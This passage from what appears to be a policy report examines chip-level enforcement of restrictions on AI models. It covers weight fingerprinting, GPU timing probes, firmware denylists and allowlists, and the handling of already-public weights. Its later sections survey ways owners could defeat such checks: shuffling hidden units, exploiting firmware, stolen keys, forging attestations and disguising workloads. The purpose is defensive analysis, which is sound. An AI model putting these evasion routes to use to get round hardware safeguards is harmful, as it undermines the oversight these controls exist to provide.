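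A faster version of the test gets much smaller p-values without millions of copies. It matches every hidden unit in A to the most similar unit in B. Units tend to match those in the same position if the models are related, and match randomly if they aren't. The test measures how closely the matches follow the original order and combines the results from all the blocks.

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version gave p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose extra training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

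But anyone can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, like the swap in the small network. A more robust version runs text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once using Gx and once using Ux. An owner who reorders G has to reorder U the same way, or the model stops working properly. If the models are related, the two matchings should therefore agree even after a shuffle.

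The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs and was almost zero for every related pair. The test still worked after the researchers replaced blocks of Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, with newly trained ones, one block at a time.

They also checked for false matches between very similar models by training two OLMo models on the same data, in different orders and from different random starting weights. At four points in training, the robust test gave values between 0.027 and 0.809, so it did not wrongly indicate that the models had a common origin.

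The robust test can compare individual blocks, which helps with models that contain only parts of another model. It matched blocks of Llama 3.2 3B to the Llama 3.1 8B blocks that Meta had pruned to make them. The faster weight test, applied to individual matrices, showed that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shared its embeddings and some of its attention matrices with Mistral 7B. Neither experiment involved quantization or the usual kind of merging, which averages the models' weights.

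The tests count a distilled model, one trained on another model's answers, as independent of the original if it started from its own random weights. This result is correct about the models' origins, but the distilled model could still have learned many of the original's dangerous capabilities. A rule that used these tests to restrict the original could therefore miss the distilled model.

Second, the tests don't show how two models are related. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. A fingerprint designed to survive fine-tuning would therefore be a poor way to enforce the forum post's rule against versions with their safeguards removed, because it would probably also match the permitted original. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) addresses this problem by combining a coarse comparison of model families with a finer one meant to separate models that share a base.

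### What timing, memory traffic and power reveal

A monitor that can't read the weights could still measure how much data the GPU moves. Suppose it sees a GPU read 35 GB from memory for each token. For an ordinary model, this could mean

- 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each,
- 35 billion at 8 bits, or
- 17.5 billion at 16 bits.

It could also be a larger mixture-of-experts model that reads only 35 GB of its weights at a time. The monitor could narrow down the possibilities by observing the sequence of operations, which depends on the number of layers and the shapes of the matrices.

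Memory traffic might identify a model's architecture, but many models share one. Zhu and colleagues' 21 models, for example, came from six separately trained base models, all with the same architecture. At the same precision and with the same software, they would produce almost the same memory traffic. It is therefore much easier to use memory traffic to distinguish types of work, and perhaps model sizes, than to identify a particular model.

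In a February 2026 study, Monfared and colleagues examine the even more basic question of whether an outsider can tell that a GPU is busy. They assume that the owner may have tampered with both the machine and the GPU, so they don't rely on the GPU's own activity counters. Instead, a remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives later if the GPU is also doing other work.

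The study tried four probes:

- **Hash search:** the GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a target, with 1 MB of memory for each thread.
- **Sequential delay:** the GPU squares large numbers over and over, where each step needs the previous result.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, using the same specialized circuits as AI models.
- **Memory residency:** the GPU stores a large block of random data and, at unpredictable moments, has to compute a hash from it.

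On a T4, a small data-center GPU, the researchers timed 300 hash searches in each of three situations. The answers took longer to arrive when the GPU was running TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, and longer still when it was running Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 GB. The matrix puzzles on an H100 also took longer when larger models were running. The delays therefore reflected the size of the load, but the same model could cause different delays depending on how heavily its owner used it.

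The residency probe gave the clearest signal. The researchers put 60 GB of random data on an H100 and ran 550 tests. When they moved the data to the computer's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, because the data had to travel back to the GPU over a slower connection. Running Qwen2.5-72B caused a similar delay because the model and the random data couldn't both fit in the GPU's memory.

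This probe could discourage an owner from secretly running a very large model, but it takes up most of the chip's memory. On an H100 with 80 GB, it leaves only 20 GB for useful work, which is still enough to hold the weights of a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A large simulation that pushed the random data out of memory would also set off the same alarm as a language model.

The other three probes use less memory, but they run continuously. Over 10-minute tests, they noticeably increased power use, and the hash and delay probes also slowed the language models. The residency probe had almost no effect on power use or speed because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes.

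Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for raising an alarm or calculate how often the alarm would be wrong. They measured power only to find how much the probes used, and did not try to recognize work from it. They use "fingerprint" to mean the tiny rounding differences that show which type of GPU did a calculation. Thousands of identical GPUs could produce the same fingerprint, and it isn't designed for identifying which model somebody else has loaded.

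### What could run in firmware

None of these studies ran its test in GPU firmware. The fingerprint tests worked on models whose format and layout the researchers already knew, and Monfared and colleagues used an ordinary program to send puzzles to the GPU. The problems raised by moving a test into firmware would depend on what that test requires.

| Method | What it reads | Reference for each listed model | Chosen inputs |
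|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | All the weights | 32 bytes | None |
| AWM | Embeddings, query and key matrices | About 2.4 GB for Llama 2 7B | None |
| REEF | Activations at one layer | About 160 KB | 200 prompts |
| Robust origin test | Activations in every block compared | The model, or its activations for the same text | The same text for both models |
| Timing probes | No weights | Normal response times for the type of GPU | Puzzles |

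The figure for AWM is based on 1.2 billion weights at 16 bits each. A denylist of 1,000 models of that size would need 2.4 TB of reference data, far more than a security processor could store. A shorter summary might work, but someone would have to test whether it still separated related models from unrelated ones. *HuRef* already condenses its invariants into a picture, but it does this so that a developer can publish a fingerprint without revealing the invariants.

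AWM's arithmetic is a smaller obstacle if the check can use the GPU. Zeng and colleagues report that a comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. For Llama 2 7B, computing the CKA tables takes roughly

2 models × 64 matrices × 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ operations

A small management core that performed a billion operations a second would need about five hours for this step alone, so the firmware would have to use the GPU's main circuits and prevent the owner's programs from interfering. Even at 30 seconds per comparison, checking a model against 1,000 entries would take over eight hours.

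The firmware would first need to find the right matrices. The researchers' files had labels, but the GPU receives unlabeled bytes, and reading a quantized model requires knowing how to unpack it. As with workload certificates, the firmware couldn't simply trust the owner to declare the layout.

The activation methods avoid this problem. REEF's reference is small because CKA needs only a table with 200 rows and 200 columns. However, the firmware can't run the model on its own, so it would depend on the owner's software to process the 200 prompts. That software could send the test prompts to a harmless model and everything else to the forbidden one. If the firmware instead used the activations from the owner's real prompts, it would need to run each listed model on the same text for comparison.

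The most practical design would probably combine methods. The firmware could first use the shapes of the matrix operations to find the few listed models with a similar architecture, then make the slower comparison of weights only with those. This would save a lot of time for ordinary fine-tuned models, but it could miss a pruned model because pruning changes the shapes. Comparing the weights of pruned models with the whole list would lose most of the time saved.

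## Blocking listed models, and the weights already public

A fingerprint can restrict a model only if the chip has a current list to compare it with. Under a denylist, the chip would refuse the models on the list and run everything else. The license and flexHEG designs already contain most of the parts needed to distribute and update such a list.

### From a new entry to a refusal

Each entry would need at least three things:

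- the hashes of the model's published files, to catch exact copies quickly
- the shapes of its main matrices, to rule out most other models
- a fingerprint for recognizing altered copies, with the score that counts as a match

The fingerprint takes up the most space. AWM, the most accurate method in the previous section, needs about 2.4 GB of reference data for a single 7-billion-parameter model. This data could stay on the machine's disk, with only its 32-byte hash in the signed list, which the chip would use to detect changes to the data. At 1 KB per entry, a list of 1,000 models would take up 1 MB. But the chip would have to refuse to load models if the data was missing, because otherwise owners could turn off the check by deleting a file.

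An update would work as follows:

1. The authority adds an entry, gives the list a higher version number and an expiry date, and signs it.
2. The owner's software downloads the list and passes it to the chip. Nvidia could ship it with the driver, which already carries the GPU's firmware.
3. The chip verifies the signature. It rejects the list if the version number is lower than the one in its protected memory, and otherwise saves the new number.
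4. When a program loads a model, the chip compares the model with the list and refuses to run it if it matches.
5. When the list expires, the chip stops loading models until it receives a newer one.

The chip could slow a listed model down instead of blocking it, as Nvidia's limiter on some 2021 graphics cards did with cryptocurrency mining.

Ordinary PCs already have a firmware denylist, called dbx. It is part of UEFI Secure Boot, the standard form of secure boot on PCs, and it lists forbidden start-up programs. Operating-system updates can add to it. Exact hashes work well there because Secure Boot also requires a valid signature. Someone who alters a forbidden program gives it a new hash but breaks its signature, so the PC still won't run it. A GPU with only a denylist would not require a signature, so it would run an altered model unless the model's fingerprint still matched one on the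 list.

Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older list, but it doesn't make anyone install a newer one. A GPU that never connects to the internet would keep its original list and could still run any model the authority blocked later. An expiry date limits this. If each list lasted 90 days, the owner of an offline machine would have to install a new one about four times a year. Aarne and Petrie propose limited lifetimes for rule updates on flexHEG devices for the same reason.

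The chip would need a reliable way to tell when 90 days had passed, since an owner can set a computer's clock back. Petrie's licenses avoid this problem by counting clock cycles, but the count stops while the chip is off. Someone could therefore store a GPU with its old list and use it years later to run a model that the authority had since forbidden.

The version number is another constraint if the chip records it by burning fuses. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per update, weekly lists would use them up in

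100 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9 years

If the authority burned a fuse for each monthly list, the fuses would run out in a little over eight years. It could instead burn a fuse only when a list adds urgent entries, but owners could then go back to any list issued since the last urgent one.

If denylists expire, whoever signs them could stop every chip from loading models by not issuing the next list, which is also the main drawback of a device license. A chip with an expired list could instead fall back on a short allowlist of models it may always run, like the baseline ruleset in the flexHEG plans.

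### Denylist or allowlist?

| | Allowlist | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown model | The chip refuses it | The chip runs it |
| Who bears the errors | Mostly people with harmless models that nobody has approved | Mostly people harmed by dangerous models that nobody has listed |
| What the chip must recognize | Exact copies of approved files | Forbidden models, including altered copies |
| Effect of a slow update | Users wait for new models | Users can run new dangerous models |

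A chip can recognize models more easily with an allowlist than with a denylist, because the owner of an approved model wants the chip to accept it. The model file can include a signature, so the chip doesn't need to store a list. Nobody would mark a forbidden model to get it blocked, so the chip has to recognize a denylisted model without help from the model's owner.

A denylist needs much less testing. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million of them, according to Nvidia. Testing each for one hour would take 3 million hours, or about four months on 1,000 machines running day and night. With a denylist, an authority could concentrate on the few that seem likely to be dangerous.

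It would have to test those few quickly, though. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* points out that the White House has so far evaluated closed models from American companies before their release, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. An American authority might therefore first see an open model on the day it is published. If testing took two weeks and the new list took another week to reach most GPUs, users could run the model for three weeks before most GPUs blocked it. An allowlist would block the model during those three weeks, so the delay would mostly be an inconvenience.

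An allowlist would also need a small denylist for models whose approval the authority had withdrawn. Exact hashes would be enough to block these models, as they are in dbx, because an altered copy would have no valid signature.

### How many harmless models would the chip block?

Suppose GPUs around the world load models 10 million times a day, and the check wrongly matches one harmless load in 100,000. The number of harmless loads it blocks each day is

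10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

Whether this is acceptable depends on how many forbidden models the check stops. Suppose people try to load one 20 times a day and the check catches 90% of these attempts. It would then make 18 correct blocks and 100 false ones, so only 15% of blocks would be correct:

18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the 10 million loads and the 90% detection rate.

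| Forbidden loads a day | False-match rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 million | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 99% |

The detection rate matters less. If the check caught only half of the 20 forbidden loads, the share of correct blocks would fall from 15% to 9%. A denylist therefore looks much better for a popular model than for one that only a handful of people want, though those few people may be more dangerous. A regulator might still accept 100 false blocks to stop 18 attempts to run a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, but probably not to stop 18 attempts to generate spam.

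These rates apply to each load, but the chip may compare each model with every entry on the list. If it wrongly matches one comparison in 100,000 and the list has 1,000 entries, the chance of a false match for each load is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

This would mean about 100,000 false blocks a day. Getting back to 100 a day would require either a false-match rate of about 1 in 100 million per comparison or a chip that first rules out most entries by their shapes.

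It would be hard to show that a fingerprint was this accurate. If a test finds no false matches in n independent comparisons, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100 million would take around 300 million comparisons. The AWM test had only 90 pairs of unrelated models, far too few to justify putting the method in firmware.

The errors would also be clustered, because a fingerprint that wrongly matches a harmless model will match it on every GPU, whenever it is loaded. If the authority added an entry that happened to match a harmless model responsible for 1% of all loads, the chips would block 100,000 harmless loads on the first day, perhaps including a hospital's transcription system, after months with hardly any errors.

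The authority could correct such a mistake by adding the harmless file's exact hash to a list of exceptions. This would be easy for a public model. A company with a private model could send just the hash without revealing the weights, but someone with a disguised copy of a forbidden model could do the same. The authority would therefore have to examine the weights before granting an exception, and some companies would have to either show it their weights or lose the use of their model.

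### What a check could do about existing copies

Hugging Face sorts derivatives into adapters, fine-tuned models, merges and quantizations when the uploader names the base model, but nobody has to do so. Altered copies can also appear very soon after a release. With a simple method, quantizing a 70-billion-parameter model mostly involves reading a 140 GB file and writing a 35 GB one. At 1 GB/s this takes

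(140 + 35) ÷ 1 = 175 seconds

or about three minutes. Uploading the result over a fast connection might take another five, so altered copies could be online within an hour, long before an authority had tested the original.

A device license would do nothing to distinguish among these copies, and a strict allowlist would refuse any file that the authority hadn't approved. The results for a denylist depend on the kind of copy:

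| Copy | Exact hash | Weight fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified release | Catches it | Catches it |
| Fine-tuned version | Misses it | Usually recognizes the base model |
| Quantized copy | Misses it, unless the authority also lists that file | Probably recognizes it, if the firmware can read the format |
| Merge | Misses it | Often recognizes a shared base model, but perhaps not the models that went into the merge |
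| Leaked model | Catches exact copies once the authority has the file | Can also catch altered copies |

**Unmodified releases** are easy to block. The authority downloads the files, hashes them and adds the hashes to the list. It should hash each tensor separately, because if it hashed whole files, changing the model's name in the metadata would get the model past the check.

A fingerprint that matches both a base model and its fine-tuned versions is useful if the regulator wants to forbid a dangerous base model, although it will also block harmless versions. If only one fine-tuned version is dangerous, the same fingerprint would probably block thousands of permitted ones.

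Exact hashes could catch some quantized copies. If a popular quantization program has 20 standard settings and always gives the same result for the same input, the authority could run the model through all 20 and list the hashes of the results in advance. But some methods adjust the rounding to suit a sample of text. Each sample can give slightly different weights, so no list of hashes could cover them all, and catching these copies would require a fingerprint.

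Merges are harder because they blur the boundary of what the rule forbids. Suppose someone averages two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. If fine-tuning added the changes a and b to the base weights, the merge is

base + t × a + (1 − t) × b

where t is the first version's share. The changes are usually small compared with the base weights, so a fingerprint looks much the same whether t is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the first version is forbidden, the firmware may be unable to tell whether the merge contains any of it. The regulator would also have to decide how much is too much. A merge with t = 0.1 might have lost the dangerous ability, or it might not, and someone would have to test it to find out.

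The developer of a leaked model, unlike that of a published one, usually wants to help block it. A developer could prepare hashes and a fingerprint for each unreleased model and hand them over as soon as that model leaked. Hashes of the original might not be enough, because quantizing a model changes its hashes, and Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model from the previous section, first appeared online in quantized form. A developer would be unwise to distribute AWM's reference data before a leak, since it consists of the model's own embeddings, query weights and key weights.

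### Encryption is too late for public weights

Encryption restricts a model only while nobody else has an unencrypted copy. If a model is already public, its developer can encrypt every copy on its own servers, but the downloaded copies will still run without a key.

A developer can cut off access to a closed model because the model runs on servers the developer controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. A developer that has published a model's weights has no equivalent way to stop people from using it, even if a government requires a license.

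Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors must know about every copy of a model to check that all of them follow a rule. They suggest keeping the weights inside a secure, closely watched data center, which is possible only for weights that have never left.

A developer could still encrypt its next model. That would help if the new model was much more dangerous than the old one, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from models already available, which anyone could go on using and fine-tuning.

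### Four options for old weights

A regulator who introduced either kind of list would have to decide what to do about the models already in use.

The first option is to approve them all. The authority could hash every public model on a certain date and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for a single model. The chip would store only the final 32-byte hash. Since 2²² is about 4.2 million, a tree of 3 million models has 22 levels, and each model would need to come with

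22 × 32 = 704 bytes

of extra hashes to prove that it was in the tree. Bulk approval would let people keep using their existing public models under a new allowlist. It would also approve every dangerous model that happened to be public on that date, while a harmless fine-tuned version made the next day would need separate approval.

A second option is to restrict only models above a threshold. The number of parameters is the simplest measure, because the authority can count them without testing the model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others are small enough for a personal device, so a high enough limit would not affect most hobbyists. However, developers keep making small models more capable, so the limit would need to fall over time. Aarne and Petrie accept a similar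 weakness in their thresholds for regulating chips, which they consider imperfect but feasible, and they recommend monitoring and renegotiating them.

A capability threshold is closer to what a regulator cares about. But firmware can't measure a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, so the authority would have to test models and add those that exceeded the threshold to the denylist. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. If that gap held, open models would reach a threshold set at the level of today's best closed model in about half a year.

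Third, the regulator could forbid named model families. The US government already does this on a small scale, without special hardware. A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending such restrictions to other Chinese models in government systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

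This option suits fingerprints best, because they are better at recognizing a model's base than at separating its derivatives. But it can be unclear which models belong to a family. The congressional investigation found that Anysphere built the main model of Cursor, its popular coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A GPU that refused everything derived from Moonshot's models would probably refuse Cursor's too. DeepSeek has also published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own model. A fingerprint would place them in the Llama family rather than DeepSeek's.

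Finally, the regulator could leave old weights alone and list only new models. This would avoid disrupting existing users, and it's what a denylist does by default. The drawback is that the best open models on that date would remain available permanently, along with anything people could make from them by fine-tuning. The risk from those models might shrink if defenses improved, since a model that finds today's software flaws is less useful once people have fixed them. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

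With a denylist, it is probably most practical to leave weights that are already public alone, except for a few models that testing has shown to be especially dangerous. Bulk approval makes more sense for an allowlist, which would otherwise block millions of models on the first day.

The current US administration seems unlikely to choose a broad restriction. A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration had a long-standing policy of strong support for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Huang, Nvidia's CEO, had urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disagreed with parts of the letter, arguing that sufficiently capable open models could help people develop biological weapons. Even for Chinese models, officials were considering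 a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose which ones they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would put the main maker of AI chips and the main host of open weights under one owner. The purchase has not closed. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved, despite Huang's brief departure as CEO in November.

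The combination matters for a denylist because Hugging Face has information that a GPU lacks. It receives complete files with their names and layouts, and often a note of the base model. It could calculate a fingerprint for each upload on ordinary servers, without guessing which bytes in memory are weights. Nvidia could then send new denylist entries to its GPUs with the next driver update. Hugging Face could also refuse to host a forbidden model, which would require no new hardware. But people could still get the model from other websites, and the GPU would still have to recognize altered copies that never passed through Hugging Face.

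There is no sign that Nvidia plans to do any of this, and its promises suggest that it will not. In its announcement, Nvidia says that Hugging Face will remain an open platform, support open models "from every model builder", and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these commitments, also lists a promise that people will be able to keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. According to the page, this promise was in Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), while the one about hardware came only from Huang.

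A denylist would be hard to reconcile with letting people download whatever they choose. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep its promises, since open models bring in GPU customers beyond the few companies that develop the leading closed models. But the promises are about Hugging Face, not which models Nvidia's GPUs will run, and a government could require a check that Nvidia didn't want. The SEC filing includes a warning that government restrictions may harm the Hugging Face platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

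NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department, in a competition inquiry, has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiry may not lead to any action, and the report doesn't suggest that officials have asked about restricting models.

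## How the checks could be defeated

A check has to withstand the chip's owner, who can change the software, refuse updates, open the case and keep trying for years. Attacks differ in how easily other people can repeat them. If someone finds a flaw in a GPU's firmware, they can publish a program that exploits it, which everyone with the same GPU can use within hours. Someone using an attack that requires a laboratory has to repeat the work for every chip. In the design for firmware licenses, Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

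| Weakness | Main defenses | What remains | Cost of repeating the attack on another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that the owner can replace | Moving the check into signed firmware | Firmware may lack access to the weights | Almost none |
| Firmware flaws and downgrades | Signed updates, rollback protection | Chips whose owners refuse updates | Almost none |
| Stolen signing keys | Secure key storage, several signers, revocation | Chips that haven't received the revocation | Almost none |
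| Physical access to the chip, its memory or its power | Secret keys kept on the chip, secure enclosure, distributed security blocks | Attackers with enough skill and equipment | From minutes of work to a laboratory job |
| Tampering in the supply chain | Audits, taking apart a sample of chips | Subtle flaws, or changes to very few chips | None if the flaw is in the design |
| Disguised work | Several independent measurements, restricted frameworks | New disguises | Almost none if someone shares the disguised file |

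### Firmware and signing keys

Most designs put the check in signed firmware because the owner can replace ordinary software. But Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signs a flawed release, any chip that hasn't updated past it will remain vulnerable indefinitely.

Rollback protection doesn't help if the owner never installs the corrected version. A cloud company usually wants security fixes, but an owner who wants to run forbidden models has a good reason to refuse this one. Expiring licenses or lists could force the update, unless the flaw also lets the owner ignore the expiry date.

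Old flaws can remain useful to attackers for years. In August 2024, a researcher claimed to have extracted root keys from Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment. The security of the whole system depends on these keys. Intel (2024) replied that the researcher had tested machines without its latest fixes and relied on vulnerabilities it had already addressed, some dating back to 2017.

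Manufacturers can reduce flaws through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Nvidia appears to have done this for security code on its GPUs' management cores, according to Petrie and Aarne. However, the specification can be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover physical interference with the chip.

A stolen signing key would be worse than most firmware flaws. With the manufacturer's key, a thief could sign firmware without the check, and every chip that trusted the key would load it. An employee could also get around the check by adding a backdoor to an official firmware release. With the authority's key, a thief could approve any model or issue an empty denylist.

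To protect their keys from theft, the authority and the manufacturer can require several signers and keep the keys in hardware security modules, which sign files without revealing the key. If a key is stolen anyway, they have to revoke it, and Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists key revocation among its features. But the revocation has to reach the chip to take effect, so the owner of an offline chip could go on using the stolen key.

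The chip's private attestation key needs protection too. Someone who extracted it could sign false reports about what the chip had run, which would defeat any rule that made license renewal depend on those reports.

### Physical attacks

Physical attacks can sometimes defeat secure boot, though designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat important checks and compare the results. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering is too expensive for some of them but not all. The same GPU could therefore be tamper-proof under a rule aimed at hobbyists but only tamper-resistant under a treaty between governments.

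It is unclear whether tampering with chips is getting easier or harder. O'Gara and colleagues report that the equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper. But Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are too small for the most common editing tools, and that defeating embedded off-switches would require thousands of precise changes to every chip.

The best public evidence for secure enclosures comes from hardware security modules. By April 2025, four modules on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne found no public report of anyone breaking any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

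This is encouraging, but these modules do a much narrower job than a GPU. Most research on physical protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip uses hundreds of watts. A model check on a popular GPU would also attract many more attackers than a specialized security module does.

### Findings on trusted execution environments

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they could defeat the trusted execution environments on recent Intel and AMD server processors if they had physical access. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, which cites the researchers. A later review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. SecurityWeek reported that the attack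 also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors. The attack would let someone forge a report about a GPU, but it wouldn't by itself let an owner load altered firmware onto one.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats the attack as out of scope, as Intel had for two other physical attacks that year. The review adds that Intel can't fix its memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, but The Hacker News (2025) says these would probably be expensive. It also reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

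Intel and AMD's position is reasonable for a cloud data center, where guards and cameras limit who can touch the machines. It is much less reassuring for a model check on a GPU in someone's home, because the owner has the kind of physical access that the companies exclude from their threat models.

Some attacks don't need physical access. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that researchers had defeated AMD's protection using only software, with a 100% success rate, and could forge its attestation reports. The same month, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research on how a malicious cloud host could infer private data from protected machines. Intel says programs can prevent this by following its security guidance.

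Manufacturers are more willing to fix flaws that software can exploit. AMD has released mitigations for one such flaw, described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD also released updates in December 2025 for a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit, although it considered the attack out of scope.

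In the October attack, the researchers also used a genuine attestation key from an Intel processor to build an automated service that issued fake attestations. Intel responded by updating its lists of revoked keys, but a verifier with an old list would still accept the fakes. A physical attack on one machine can therefore help people who never touch it, at least until every verifier has the new list.

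Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar problem with encrypted models. If a developer retires a program because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its permission to decrypt the weights, an attacker can run the old program again and use it to get the weights. The developer has to prevent this in the service that releases the keys, since the chip may still accept the old program as genuine.

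### Tampering before the chip is sold

An attacker could also weaken the check before the chip reaches its owner, either by adding a flaw to the design or by altering some of the finished chips. Petrie and Aarne are especially concerned about governments that help design the hardware meant to restrict them, because such a government might add a subtle weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake.

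Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of the chips contain a change that inspectors can recognize, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If someone has altered 1% of a million chips, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If they have altered only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling is therefore useful against a plan to divert a data center's worth of altered chips, but not against someone who needs only a few.

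Inspectors might also fail to recognize the change. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, hidden modifications become harder to find, although attackers also have more trouble locating security features. Aarne and Petrie's plan to compare guarantee processors from two rival blocs would help inspectors spot such modifications.

### Disguised work

A chip can misclassify what it is running even if nobody has tampered with it. O'Gara and colleagues expect some owners to change the measurable patterns of their work so it no longer looks like AI, or to divide it among several data centers. An enclosure can't prevent these attacks because they use the chip normally.

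Petrie and Aarne suggest combining independent measurements, such as power use and memory traffic, so that an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. This should make disguises harder to design. But an owner who finds a working disguise can share the disguised model with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

### Thousands of chips or one

The main argument for imperfect hardware checks is that a large AI project needs many chips. Petrie's embedded off-switches are mainly meant to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking at least 10,000 chips, which gives the attackers a budget of

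$1 billion ÷ 10,000 = $100,000 per chip

The next table compares this with a much cheaper attack. The two training runs are examples from Petrie and Aarne. The number of chips needed to run each model is estimated from the size of its weights alone, assuming 80 GB of memory per chip. The last column assumes that each compromised chip has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project, so the chance of escaping detection with n chips is 0.999ⁿ.

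| Project | Chips | Cost at $100,000 each | Cost at $1,000 each | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | 16,000 | $1.6 billion | $16 million | 1 in 9 million |
| Training DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) | 2,048 | $205 million | $2 million | 13% |
| Running DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits | 5 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 99.5% |
| Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 1 | $100,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |

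The argument is strong for training if each chip is expensive to unlock. The exact chances of detection are less meaningful, because discoveries would not really be independent. One whistleblower could expose a whole project. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, and perhaps to tamper with few enough chips to report them as lost. Secrecy on a larger scale is still possible. They note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions fraud.

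Someone who runs a downloaded model on one machine has far less to hide. They don't need to involve anyone else, and inspectors are unlikely to visit their home.

The cost of an attack can be divided into two parts:

total cost = cost of finding the method + chips × cost per chip

Suppose a laboratory method costs $1 million to develop and $100,000 to use on each chip, while a software method costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to use. For one chip, the laboratory method is cheaper, at $1.1 million. The two cost the same at 90 chips, and for 16,000 chips the software method saves about $1.6 billion. If its inventors publish the software method, anyone can use it almost for free, including people with only one GPU.

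A physical attack can be cheap on a large scale too. Suppose someone found an attack on a GPU's model check that took 15 minutes per chip and used inexpensive, reusable equipment. Unlocking 16,000 chips would take

16,000 × 0.25 = 4,000 hours

or about ten weeks for ten people. Nobody has reported such an attack on a GPU, but the 2025 findings on server processors make it unwise to assume that physical attacks will always be slow and expensive.

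O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to defeat a limit on how many chips an owner may connect. Those devices could link clusters that were supposed to stay separate, so the attacker wouldn't have to unlock every chip. The difficulty of unlocking many chips is a better safeguard for device licenses, because each chip needs its own permission.

It also applies to some uses of finished models. A company that offered a forbidden model to millions of people would need thousands of GPUs and would have trouble keeping the service secret.

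### How secure is secure enough?

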